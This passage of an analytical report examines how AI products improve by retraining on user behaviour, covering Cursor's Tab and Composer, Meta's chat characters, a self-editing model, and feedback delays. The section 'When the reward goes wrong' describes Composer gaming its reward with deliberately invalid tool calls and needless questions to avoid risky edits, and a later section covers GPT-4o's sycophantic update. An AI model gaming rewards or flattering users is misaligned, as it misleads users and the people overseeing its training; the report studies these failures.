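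The study also suggests a weakness in Online Experiential Learning, because its training step is a form of self-distillation. An assistant that learned this way might keep improving at bookkeeping but still use last year's tax rate. A developer could store the tax rate in a note and train the bookkeeping skill into the weights. However, the comparison used a small model with its reasoning mode switched off, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* warns that larger models may behave differently.

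### A model that edits its own weights

All the training methods so far rely on an optimiser, a program that calculates how each weight should change. Fan and colleagues removed the optimiser in their November 2026 paper on self-editing models. They gave a model with 27 billion weights its own graded answers to practice problems in mathematics, a programming environment in which it could change its weights, and a limited number of test runs. They blocked every standard training method.

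The model repaired a damaged copy of itself and also improved the undamaged original. In eight sessions on the original, it submitted an edit three times and withdrew its edit five times. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems the model had never seen. This edit added the same small amount to one type of setting throughout the network, after which fewer answers reached the length limit before finishing. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated a single sentence 549 times without answering. In an earlier session, 96% of the answers the model finished were correct, so its main fault was failing to stop. The edit appears to have helped the model finish its answers more than it improved its mathematics.

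The ability depended heavily on model size. A 2-billion-weight model from the same family made no edit and described itself as having no weights to change. A 4-billion-weight model made edits that broke it, then withdrew them at the end. A 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The smaller models guessed, while the largest measured its internal activity and dropped changes that failed its tests. Each smaller model had only one full session on its own weights, so the pattern rests on very few runs.

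Every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the previous one, so the gains did not build on each other. The experiment therefore does not show what more experience would add. It also used practice problems with known answers, not records from users. If the method carried over to bookkeeping, it might mainly affect within-user learning. A session took a few hours on a single chip, so the bakery's private version would be cheap to create but still expensive to run.

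### Practice without the public

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a data flywheel without public users, built around a model that operates computers and phones through their screens. The latest version of the model attempts tasks on thousands of virtual machines, and a filter sends its good attempts to fine-tuning and its weaker ones to an earlier, broader stage of training. After reinforcement learning, the improved model produces a larger share of good attempts.

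Language models wrote many of the tasks, using Wikipedia pages and the functions of 690 websites, and programmed some new games. In the games, a script reads the score. When a website task has no answer to check, UI-TARS-2 judges its own attempts from the text record and the last five screenshots. It marked a fair number of failed attempts as successful, but training on these judgments still worked, perhaps because even failed attempts contained many correct steps. The flywheel still needs people, but the developer can hire them. Paid annotators spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked and corrected the model's actions as it went along.

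Reinforcement learning took place mostly in web browsers, yet it raised the success rate on desktop tasks from 43.0% to 47.5% and on Android phone tasks from 64.6% to 73.3%. The average score on 15 games rose from 44% to 60% of the human score. Gains varied between games, and in one the score fell by a quarter. ByteDance's researchers think that performance on some games had reached the limit of the underlying model's reasoning, which more practice alone would not overcome.

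The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer system that automates more of this loop. It analyses the model's failures and generates new tasks that target them, in both real and simulated environments. This weakens the argument that only a large number of customers can supply rare cases, because a developer can look for the cases its model gets wrong. But the developer is limited to cases that it or its model can produce. It could easily invent an insurance claim for a burnt oven, but it would struggle to invent the odd way one bakery has recorded its flour deliveries since 1998.

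ByteDance also tried something close to the merging on which Patel's forecast depends. It trained separate specialists for browsing, general web tasks, games and other tools, all from the same starting weights, and then took a weighted average:

merged weights = α₁ × (weights of specialist 1) + α₂ × (weights of specialist 2) + …

The α values add up to 1. On tasks that needed several skills, the merged model did almost as well as the best specialist in each field. This shows that separately learned skills can sometimes be combined in one model without further training. But there were only a few specialists, and their skills did not conflict, whereas the habits of different firms can.

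### How many users the experiments needed

The table sets out how far each study answers the three questions.

| Study | Did more experience help? | Did the gain transfer? | Did other abilities survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Experiential Learning | Yes over several rounds, with a limit in each | To new maps; no test on other games or real users | Yes, on one test |
| *Echo* | Yes, but only on text overlap | Yes, to programmers at other organisations | No measurement |
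| Han and colleagues | No test; only the weight on hearts varied | To live users, mainly in emotional conversations | Helpfulness and safety scores fell |
| *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | No separate test of the amount | To later years, with self-distillation | Depended on the method |
| Fan and colleagues | No test | To new mathematics problems | Main result covers mathematics only |
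| *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* | Yes, with plateaus in some games | To desktops, phones and some new games | No before-and-after test of unrelated abilities |

The amount of use behind these results varied widely. Tencent's product had more than 10,000 daily users, who each triggered an average of 273 requests a day, or about 2.7 million in total. The 50,000 examples in the main training set equal less than 2% of one day's requests. Filtering must have removed many requests, but a competitor with a tenth of the users could probably have collected as many examples within weeks. In the scaling test, a shortage of chips limited the amount of data.

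Meta needed far more usage because its signal was rare. About one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the 100,000 hearts in the training data correspond to roughly 100 million messages. The live test also needed a lot of usage. Even with a million prompts per version, the margin of error for the 9.7% rise runs from under 1% to almost 19%. A small developer might be able to train on such a signal but have too few users to tell whether the training had worked.

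An accounting assistant would get frequent corrections from accountants and much rarer queries from the tax office. A developer with many clients would have a real advantage in learning from the queries. Training on simulated year-end accounts could replace some of this experience, but only where a program or a reliable judge can tell good accounts from bad ones.

None of these experiments varied the number of users while keeping the number of records the same. Tencent's 200,000 examples could have come from a few hundred programmers with similar projects or from thousands with different ones. A developer could test how much the variety of sources matters by training two copies of a model on equal numbers of corrections, one set from 100 firms and the other from 10,000.

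## Products that retrain on their users' behaviour

Some companies have spent months repeatedly retraining widely used products on their users' behaviour. The best-documented examples are two coding tools from Cursor and a family of chat characters from Meta. Their developers report successive improvements. Forecasters need to know what improved and how much of the improvement came from the usage data.

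### Cursor Tab

Cursor makes an AI-assisted code editor. After every keystroke, its Tab model predicts the programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reported that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, about 150 times as many as Tencent's code completion tool.

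Many of these requests have no good answer, because nobody could tell from the code what the programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion is distracting. GitHub's Copilot, a rival tool, apparently dealt with this in 2022 through a separate filter. The filter looked at 11 features, such as the programming language and the programmer's response to the previous suggestion, and blocked any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

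0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion is therefore worthwhile only when p is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for jumps to other parts of the code.

Tab learns through policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning whose calculations are valid only for choices made by the current version of the model. Cursor therefore has to release each new checkpoint to users before it can take the next training step. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab would have received about 25 to 33 million requests.

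The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together these figures give

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

For the same number of requests, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer useless ones. If Tab had only learned to withhold about a fifth of its suggestions, and programmers would have rejected every one of those, the acceptance rate would have risen by 27%. No filter is that accurate, so the suggestions probably improved somewhat too. But most of the gain could have come from withholding bad suggestions, which helps programmers but doesn't enable Tab to write any code it couldn't write before.

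### Cursor Composer

Composer is Cursor's agent. A user might ask it to fix a bug, and it then reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Developers usually train such agents in simulations. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, argue that it is fairly easy to simulate the computer an agent works on, but much harder to simulate the person giving it instructions. In 2026 Cursor therefore described how it also trains Composer on the reactions of real users. One round has five steps:

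1. Cursor releases a checkpoint to people who let the editor choose a model for them, and the software records how they respond.
2. Cursor's systems turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights on the basis of the rewards.
4. The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions.
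5. If no score has fallen significantly, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

The whole round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day and nearly all the data is on-policy. The rewards are still noisy, and each round needs a large batch of interactions to make any progress.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The first two are better measures of quality, and both changes are small. The largest change is in speed, which is weak evidence of how hard a problem Composer can solve. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users, the margins of error or the number of training rounds behind these results, so readers cannot convert them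 into a rate of improvement.

Composer made larger advances in other ways. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor took a Chinese open-weight model, continued its pretraining on code, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Users contributed indirectly, because the mix of simulated tasks reflects what people most often ask for. Composer 2.5 started from the same model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* shows that it raised the score on CursorBench from 52.2% to 63.2%, and on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, from 61.7% to 69.3%. Cursor attributed the improvement to more training, more complex simulated environments and new learning methods.

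Live training was still running at that point, and Cursor has not published a version of these scores without it. Judging by Cursor's own explanation, though, the agent seems to learn most of what it can do in simulation, and live training then adapts it to its users.

### Meta's chat characters

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind these characters, a fine-tuned version of Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024, and the other eight followed over the next eight months.

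After each release, Meta filters the new conversations for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and balances what is left. For example, no single character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, however popular it is. Trained annotators then read a conversation with two possible replies and choose the more engaging one. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite some of the poor replies. Meta uses their choices to train a preference model, which gives every reply a score r such that

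chance that annotators prefer reply A to reply B = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reply that scores one point more than another should win about 73% of such comparisons.

Next, several models write replies to recent user messages, and the best-scoring replies become examples for fine-tuning. Some of these replies come from a model with 405 billion weights that Meta considers too expensive to run for the public, so the released model partly learns from a stronger one. Reinforcement learning then raises the preference score further. Most of the training prompts come from users, but the main reward is based on trained annotators' preferences.

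Finally, Meta gives the new version to about 10% of users for seven days and compares them with another 10% who keep the old one. Engagement breadth is the average share of days a person uses the product. Engagement depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used it at all. The table gives the change in each with its approximate 95% margin. The last two columns show how often the preference model rated the new version's replies better than the old version's, on conversations from the public and from Meta's internal testers.

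| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, public | Preferred, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | September 2024 | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | September 2024 | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | October 2024 | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | November 2024 | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
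| V13 | January 2025 | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | March 2025 | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight releases as positive, and the largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. That count is slightly generous, since V8's breadth fell a little and only V10, V11, V13 and V14 improved clearly on both measures. Still, repeated gains of this size in randomised tests are hard to dismiss. If each version was tested against the one before it and every gain lasted, the gains would compound to about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth.

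After only a week, it is uncertain whether they lasted. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people change their prompts in response to the model, which can bias A/B tests in either direction. Users may like a new style of conversation mainly because it is new. But if a model has improved only at certain tasks, a short test may miss the improvement because people have not yet thought to try them.

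### How much of Meta's improvement came from users

Some of the gains came from adding pictures. V9 introduced them on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, nearly all of V9's improvement. V10's characters could also send them unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for V10's 2.1% gain. A change of reinforcement learning method added another 1.5% in a separate test. Meta's engineers could have made these changes even if the model had learned nothing from users.

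Most of the gain in instruction following also came too early to be an effect of public use. The IF-Eval score rose from 59.2% for V2 to 84.8% for V6 and V7, which both came out before the launch, when Meta was relying mainly on internal testers and annotators. After seven months of public use, V14 scored 86.7%, about the same as the 87.5% scored by the general-purpose Llama model from which Meta fine-tuned V7. A more specific measure, how often a character broke its creator's instructions, fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, but most of that improvement also came before the launch.

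The best evidence that use itself helped is Meta's comparison of new and old conversations. Meta trained two copies of the same checkpoint, one on messages to the latest version and the other on messages to earlier versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on newer messages scored 10.6% higher on depth and 1.6% higher on breadth. Nothing else differed, so this gain depends on continuing to run a product and collect its logs. The comparison shows the value of recent data but doesn't test whether twice as many users would have helped.

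The annotators' judgements also went out of date. A preference model trained on comparisons up to November 2024 agreed with the annotators on 62% of one type of comparison from late December, and on 55% of another, in which the annotators had chatted with the character themselves. Guessing would give 50%. Training on the December batch raised agreement to 74% and 67%, with almost no loss on the older batches. A competitor that bought Meta's old logs and annotations would therefore get much less from them than Meta did when they were new.

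The model became more engaging without becoming much more capable in general. From V8 to V14, the gains in engagement depth compound to about 60%. Over the same period, scores rose from 83.2% to 84.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 55.4% to 58.7% on a mathematics test. On MBPP, a test of simple programming, the score fell from 70.0% to 55.8%. These results are unsurprising because Meta wanted the model to be good company and mixed in ordinary training data only to keep such scores respectable.

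### When the reward goes wrong

Cursor designed Tab's rewards so that showing nothing scores zero, which is better than the negative reward the model can expect from a poor suggestion. In training, Composer learned two other, unintended ways to avoid a negative reward.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then didn't count. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

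The second was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user needless questions. A good agent should sometimes ask what the user means, but the reward never penalised asking too many questions, and without a correction the share of replies containing edits would have collapsed. Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward. An accounting assistant might go wrong in the same way if its reward counted only the entries that an accountant corrected. It would learn to keep its measured error rate low by leaving every difficult payment for the accountant.

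Meta looked for a usable reward in its users' reactions and did not find one. Its researchers trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, give a thumbs-up or react in other ways. They concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- People tend to withhold a thumbs-up until they get a final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over useful questions. In Composer's case the bias ran the other way.
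- People often react as a conversation ends, the habit that taught the chatbot in the study by Han and colleagues to say "bye".
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, attract a different balance of reactions from others, so a model can predict the reaction by recognising the activity without judging the reply.
- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the reaction to the latest reply.

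Meta used two of the predictions, whether a user would continue and whether they would give a thumbs-up, but only to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues describe the use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

Optimising for annotators' preferences without limit was also unsafe. V12 had the highest preference win rate on public conversations, at 70.7%, but it was the only version to lose depth. Training had pushed it towards replies that the preference model could not judge reliably. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. That limit may be too simple, because V14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. The clearer sign of trouble in V12 was its internal win rate, which was 27 points lower than its public one.

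Training on logs can pass a model's bad habits to its next version even when the reward does not favour them. Meta removed all emojis from the text the preference model scored, so they could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the model imitated the style of its own earlier replies in the conversation. Meta now cleans the conversations before training on them.

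### OpenAI's flattering update

The best-known failure of this kind was the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

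OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a preliminary explanation. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The user ratings were probably not the only cause, but people do sometimes give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

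OpenAI's usual tests did not catch the problem. The model did well on the automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users in the A/B test appeared to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the release was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that it will let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

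### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, because it can exploit every part of the system that collects and scores reactions. They argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and nothing shows that the score is wrong. Real users want their software to work and will react when it does not, so each attempt at cheating "essentially becomes a bug report".

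This argument is reasonable for code, where users usually find out within an hour or so whether an edit was any good. But it assumes that the reward captures what users want, and Composer's reward had been encouraging it to ask needless questions. The usage data contained evidence of this problem, but someone at Cursor had to monitor how often Composer edited code to find it.

The GPT-4o episode only partly fits the argument. Real use exposed the flattery within days, after all the planned tests had missed it. But by then the update had reached everyone, and the users who tried it first had helped get it approved. People notice a program crashing more easily than they notice an undeserved compliment. In bookkeeping, mistakes can take much longer to surface. An accountant could be satisfied with a set of accounts until the tax office queries it a year later. If the assistant retrained every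 five hours, as Composer can, it would have gone through well over a thousand more checkpoints by then.

### Repeated gains without a learning curve

These products are strong evidence that developers can retrain on usage repeatedly and keep improving the measures they care about. However, none of the developers varied the number of users, which is the important gap for forecasting. Cursor and Meta also changed their methods, features and data while their models learned, so neither set of results gives a value for the returns exponent a. Meta's gains do not shrink steadily from one version to the next, but this is weak evidence against diminishing returns, because the gains do not visibly follow the amount of data and the largest ones may simply reflect the best engineering.

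*AIGQ* (2026) isolates the effect of frequent updates. It describes a model that suggests searches to shoppers on the home page of Taobao, the Chinese online marketplace. The model retrains every day by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on clicks. In a ten-day A/B test, the version with daily updates got consistently higher click-through rates than the version without them. A separate 30-day test of the whole system found 10.3% more orders attributed to its suggestions, but that figure also includes the effect of everything else new about the model.

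Suggesting a search is a small, repetitive decision with an immediate result, like Tab's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds the same pattern in other industries. Companies usually apply reinforcement learning to one narrow part of an existing system, where the same decision recurs often and feedback arrives quickly, and the improvement is incremental. Composer is the main exception among the products in this section, as its tasks are long and varied, and its published gains from live training are the smallest.

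By late 2026, more companies were selling or using some version of the loop. In November, Microsoft added tools to Foundry, its platform for business AI, that let a customer's experts rate and comment on an agent's work (Dotson, 2026, *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models*). Customers can also use their own data to train supported models with reinforcement learning. This is within-user learning, and as at Meta, trained people supply much of the judgement.

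Cursor has moved towards using its logs in bulk. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor had become Grok Build by the end of November. The two companies had already worked together on Grok 4.5, a general model released in July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* states that the model's training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering both code and how programmers work with agents. This pools usage data on a very large scale and, unlike Composer's live loop, feeds a model that also does legal and financial work. But the model was trained on the logs as a fixed dataset before release, and Cursor has not reported how it would have performed without them.

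For reinforcement learning, Cursor used problems it had built for the purpose. Many had to be hard enough that even the best models failed, because a model learns nothing new from tasks it can already do. Engineers specified a problem and a way to check the answer, and large groups of AI agents then built and tested the environment. Cursor chose to build its hardest problems even though it has plenty of customers, whereas Patel expected the best model to attract harder work from customers and learn from that. In November, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* attributed the next large step to a bigger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours.

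## How update cycles and slow feedback limit the pace

Cursor can release a new Composer checkpoint every five hours, but a tax office may take a year to query a set of accounts. The simple model of the usage loop left out both update and feedback delays. In that model, every job improves the AI immediately, so the growth rates are upper limits. How far real growth falls below them depends on how long each round of learning takes and which parts of it a developer can shorten.

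### The stages of a cycle

A record of use goes through six stages before it improves the product.

| Stage | What takes the time | Effect of more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent's own work, and waiting for people to send files or answer questions | Shortens only the agent's work |
| Known outcome | Waiting for the accountant, the bank or the tax office to react | None, unless a program can check the result |
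| Collected batch | Waiting for enough results to outweigh the noise | Little; more users shorten it |
| Training | Turning records into rewards and adjusting the weights | Shortens it |
| Testing | Automated tests, then trials with people | Shortens only the automated tests |
| Release | Approval, and loading the new weights onto servers | Little |

Composer's update cycle is short partly because its users respond quickly. Jackson and colleagues report that most sessions are short and that feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. Meta tests its chat characters in seven-day trials, and that step alone takes more than thirty times as long as Composer's whole cycle.

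Suppose the accounting assistant's cycle takes 100 days: 1 for the work, 60 for the results to arrive, 10 to fill a batch, 14 for training, 14 for testing (half of it automated) and 1 for release. If more computing power speeds up only training and automated testing, ten times as much would cut the cycle to about 81 days, and an unlimited amount would cut it to 79.

The developer can start a new round before finishing the previous one. It could release a checkpoint every week, each trained on the results of work done three months earlier. The mathematics therefore needs two separate delays: the update cycle τ (the time between releases) and the feedback latency L (the time between an action and a usable result).

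### Adding delay to the loop

The clearest case is ab = 1, in which data grows exponentially at the rate k if there is no delay. Suppose that results arrive at once but the developer releases a checkpoint only every τ years. Between releases the old checkpoint goes on working at the same quality, so use stays constant and data grows in a straight line. A stock of D at one release becomes D(1 + kτ) at the next, which gives an average growth rate of

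g = ln(1 + kτ)/τ

Now suppose that the developer updates the model continuously but each result takes L years to arrive. Today's new data then comes from the model as it was L years ago:

dD/dt = k × D(t − L)

Trying D = e^(gt) as a solution gives

g = k·e^(−gL)

Because g appears on both sides of the equation, finding it requires a numerical method. The table gives the yearly growth rates for a slow loop (k = 1) and a fast one (k = 10).

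| Length of delay | Releases this far apart, k = 1 | Releases this far apart, k = 10 | Results this late, k = 1 | Results this late, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| One week | 0.99 | 9.1 | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| One month | 0.96 | 7.3 | 0.93 | 6.0 |
| Three months | 0.89 | 5.0 | 0.82 | 3.8 |
| One year | 0.69 | 2.4 | 0.57 | 1.7 |

Delay matters most when the loop is otherwise fast. In the slow loop, data grows 2.7-fold each year without delay, 2-fold with yearly releases and about 2.3-fold with a three-month latency. In the fast loop, it grows 22,000-fold each year without delay, but only 11-fold with yearly releases and 46-fold with a three-month latency. A year's latency slows growth more than yearly releases do, because every record waits a full year before training uses it, rather than six months on average.

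The best way to speed up the loop also depends on k. With yearly releases and k at 1, doubling the usable data from each unit of use raises the growth rate from 0.69 to 1.10, while releasing twice as often raises it only to 0.81. With k at 10, doubling the data raises the growth rate from 2.4 to 3.0, while releasing twice as often raises it to 3.6. A developer with a very productive loop would therefore gain more from improving its release process than from getting more feedback from each session.

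All this assumes exponential growth, which may be too generous. In the earlier worked case, where ab was 0.2, the assistant's data was growing by only about 13% a year by its tenth year. A checkpoint three months out of date would then have learned from about 3% less data, and its quality would be 0.3% lower. If ab is above 1, a fixed delay matters much more, because it prevents the stock of data from becoming infinite in a finite time. The data arriving in any period depends on an earlier, finite stock, so the total stays finite even though growth still speeds up from one period to the next.

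### Longer tasks give later and clearer feedback

Agents are taking on longer jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this with a time horizon, based on how long tasks take a human expert. An agent with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour. In March 2025, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a month of full-time work around September 2027.

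An agent may finish a 27-hour job in much less than 27 hours, so a time horizon doesn't measure how long feedback takes. But the longer the job, the later people look at the result. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours, or less often. They expect feedback to be rarer but "crisper", because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. For example, an accountant who checks the finished accounts for the year can say whether they are right, while approving one entry for oven repairs shows little about that.

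Verdicts become scarcer as tasks get longer. A bare pass or fail contains at most one bit of information, however long the job was. Ten thousand verdicts on five-minute edits cover about 830 hours of human work, whereas ten thousand on 27-hour jobs cover 270,000 hours, or about 135 working years. A developer with many customers could collect the verdicts on the longer jobs in days, while a small one might wait most of a year. The number of users may therefore matter more for longer tasks than it did for Tencent's code completion tool.

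How soon this will matter is uncertain, because estimates of time horizons are less reliable than estimates of their growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. If Naam is right, agents will keep doing mostly short jobs for longer than the chart suggests, and their feedback will stay quick.

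### When outcomes take months

Some work takes a long time to show results, however fast the agent is. A surgeon can see within days whether a wound is healing, but needs years to learn whether an artificial hip lasts. A lawyer may not find out whether a contract clause works until there is a dispute and a court rules on it. If the bakery opens a second shop on an AI system's advice, its owner may need several seasons to judge the decision, and by then a new competitor or higher rents may have affected the result. A developer with a thousand clients instead of one gets a thousand such results, but the first doesn't arrive any sooner.

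AI has so far progressed fastest on tasks where results can be checked quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Vague feedback and slow feedback are different obstacles. The result of a hip replacement is fairly clear but comes late, while readers can judge an essay immediately but may disagree about it.

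Some of the feedback in AI research is slow. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a forum post that adapts the AI Futures Project's model, distinguishes the judgement researchers need to predict which small experiments will work at full scale from the judgement they need to tell whether measured gains have real value. The second kind is hard to measure and needs real-world tests. If AI improves at both equally fast, the model predicts that AI will outperform the top experts in June 2027. If it improves at the second kind only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. The one-sixth figure is an assumption, so the post shows only how much slow feedback could matter.

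Most jobs produce both quick and slow results, and a fast loop will learn almost entirely from the quick ones. Suppose half the assistant's usable records arrive at once, as edits from accountants, and half arrive a year later, as decisions from the tax office. The growth rate then solves

g = k(½ + ½e^(−g))

With k at 10, g is about 5.03, almost exactly what the edits alone would produce. By the time the tax office has reacted to one year's work, the edits have multiplied so much that its decisions make up only 0.65% of the new data, compared with about a third when k is 1. A rapidly improving assistant could therefore become excellent at producing accounts that accountants approve while learning very little about whether those accounts are correct. The developer could give the tax decisions more weight, but it would then be relying on a small number of old records.

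The developer could avoid some of the wait by training a second model on ten years of past tax decisions to predict whether the tax office will query a new return, and using that prediction as an immediate reward. Doctors do something similar when they judge a treatment by blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. This shortens the delay but introduces error, which may grow as the assistant learns to produce returns unlike those in the old cases.

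### Why old data teaches less

Late results are also less useful for reinforcement learning because they describe an earlier version of the model. Suppose the assistant used to book repairs as equipment without checking, but has since learned to ask about doubtful payments. Its old logs contain many penalties for failing to ask, so training on them would keep pushing it to ask until it queried every payment, even routine electricity bills. Jackson and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping Composer's data on-policy or nearly so. They think older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

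There is a standard correction, which weights each old record by how likely the new version would be to produce the same reply:

weight = (new version's probability of the reply) ÷ (old version's probability of the reply)

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences between versions compound. If the new version gives each token a 1% higher probability, a 100-token reply gets a weight of 2.7, but a 1,000-token reply gets a weight of about 21,000. A few long records can then dominate the batch. Developers usually cap the weights, which stabilizes training but discards some of the information in the old records. The problem is worst for long jobs, which produce long records as well as late results.

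Laboratories accept slightly outdated training data in exchange for speed. In asynchronous training, one group of chips generates attempts while another adjusts the weights, so neither has to wait. The model may go through several updates before training uses an attempt, and the longest attempts tend to be the most out of date because they take longest to finish. That gap is small compared with the thousand or more updates that could separate the current accounting assistant from the version that a late tax query concerns.

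Such a query could still be useful if the tax office states how the bakery should have booked the oven, because the developer can then fine-tune the model on the right answer, whichever version made the mistake. An explicit correction like this stays useful until the tax law changes, which is much longer than a score for the old version's behaviour does.

If records lose a fixed percentage of their value each year, at a continuous rate δ, the loop's growth rate falls by exactly δ, whatever the latency. Records that lose half their value each year have a δ of 0.69. With a three-month latency, growth drops from 0.82 to 0.12 in the slow loop and from 3.8 to 3.1 in the fast loop. Unlike delay, ageing data therefore hurts slow loops most in relative terms, because a fast loop replaces its old records before they lose much value. For a developer with few users, data could go out of date about as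 fast as it arrives.

### Delay by choice

Developers can also delay release on purpose, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos for internal use from February to June 2026. Patel argues that if models learned mainly from deployment, a competitor with a worse model could use such a delay to catch up.

The exponential loop gives a rough estimate of how much the competitor would gain in those four months. With k at 1 and no other delays, its data would multiply by 1.4, and if the returns exponent a is 0.1, its model would improve by about 3%. With k at 10, its data would multiply by 28 and its model would improve by about 40%. A developer that was 10% ahead would keep its lead if it waited in the first case but lose it in the second. The pressure to release early and to shorten testing would therefore be greatest when models were changing fastest. Patel's comparison slightly overstates the loss,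 because Anthropic's staff were using Mythos for real work during those months and could have supplied some of the same experience, though not much of it in bookkeeping.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists speed limits on AI that improves itself among five principles for legislation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommended developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei said might become longer. The company also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to work on safeguards.

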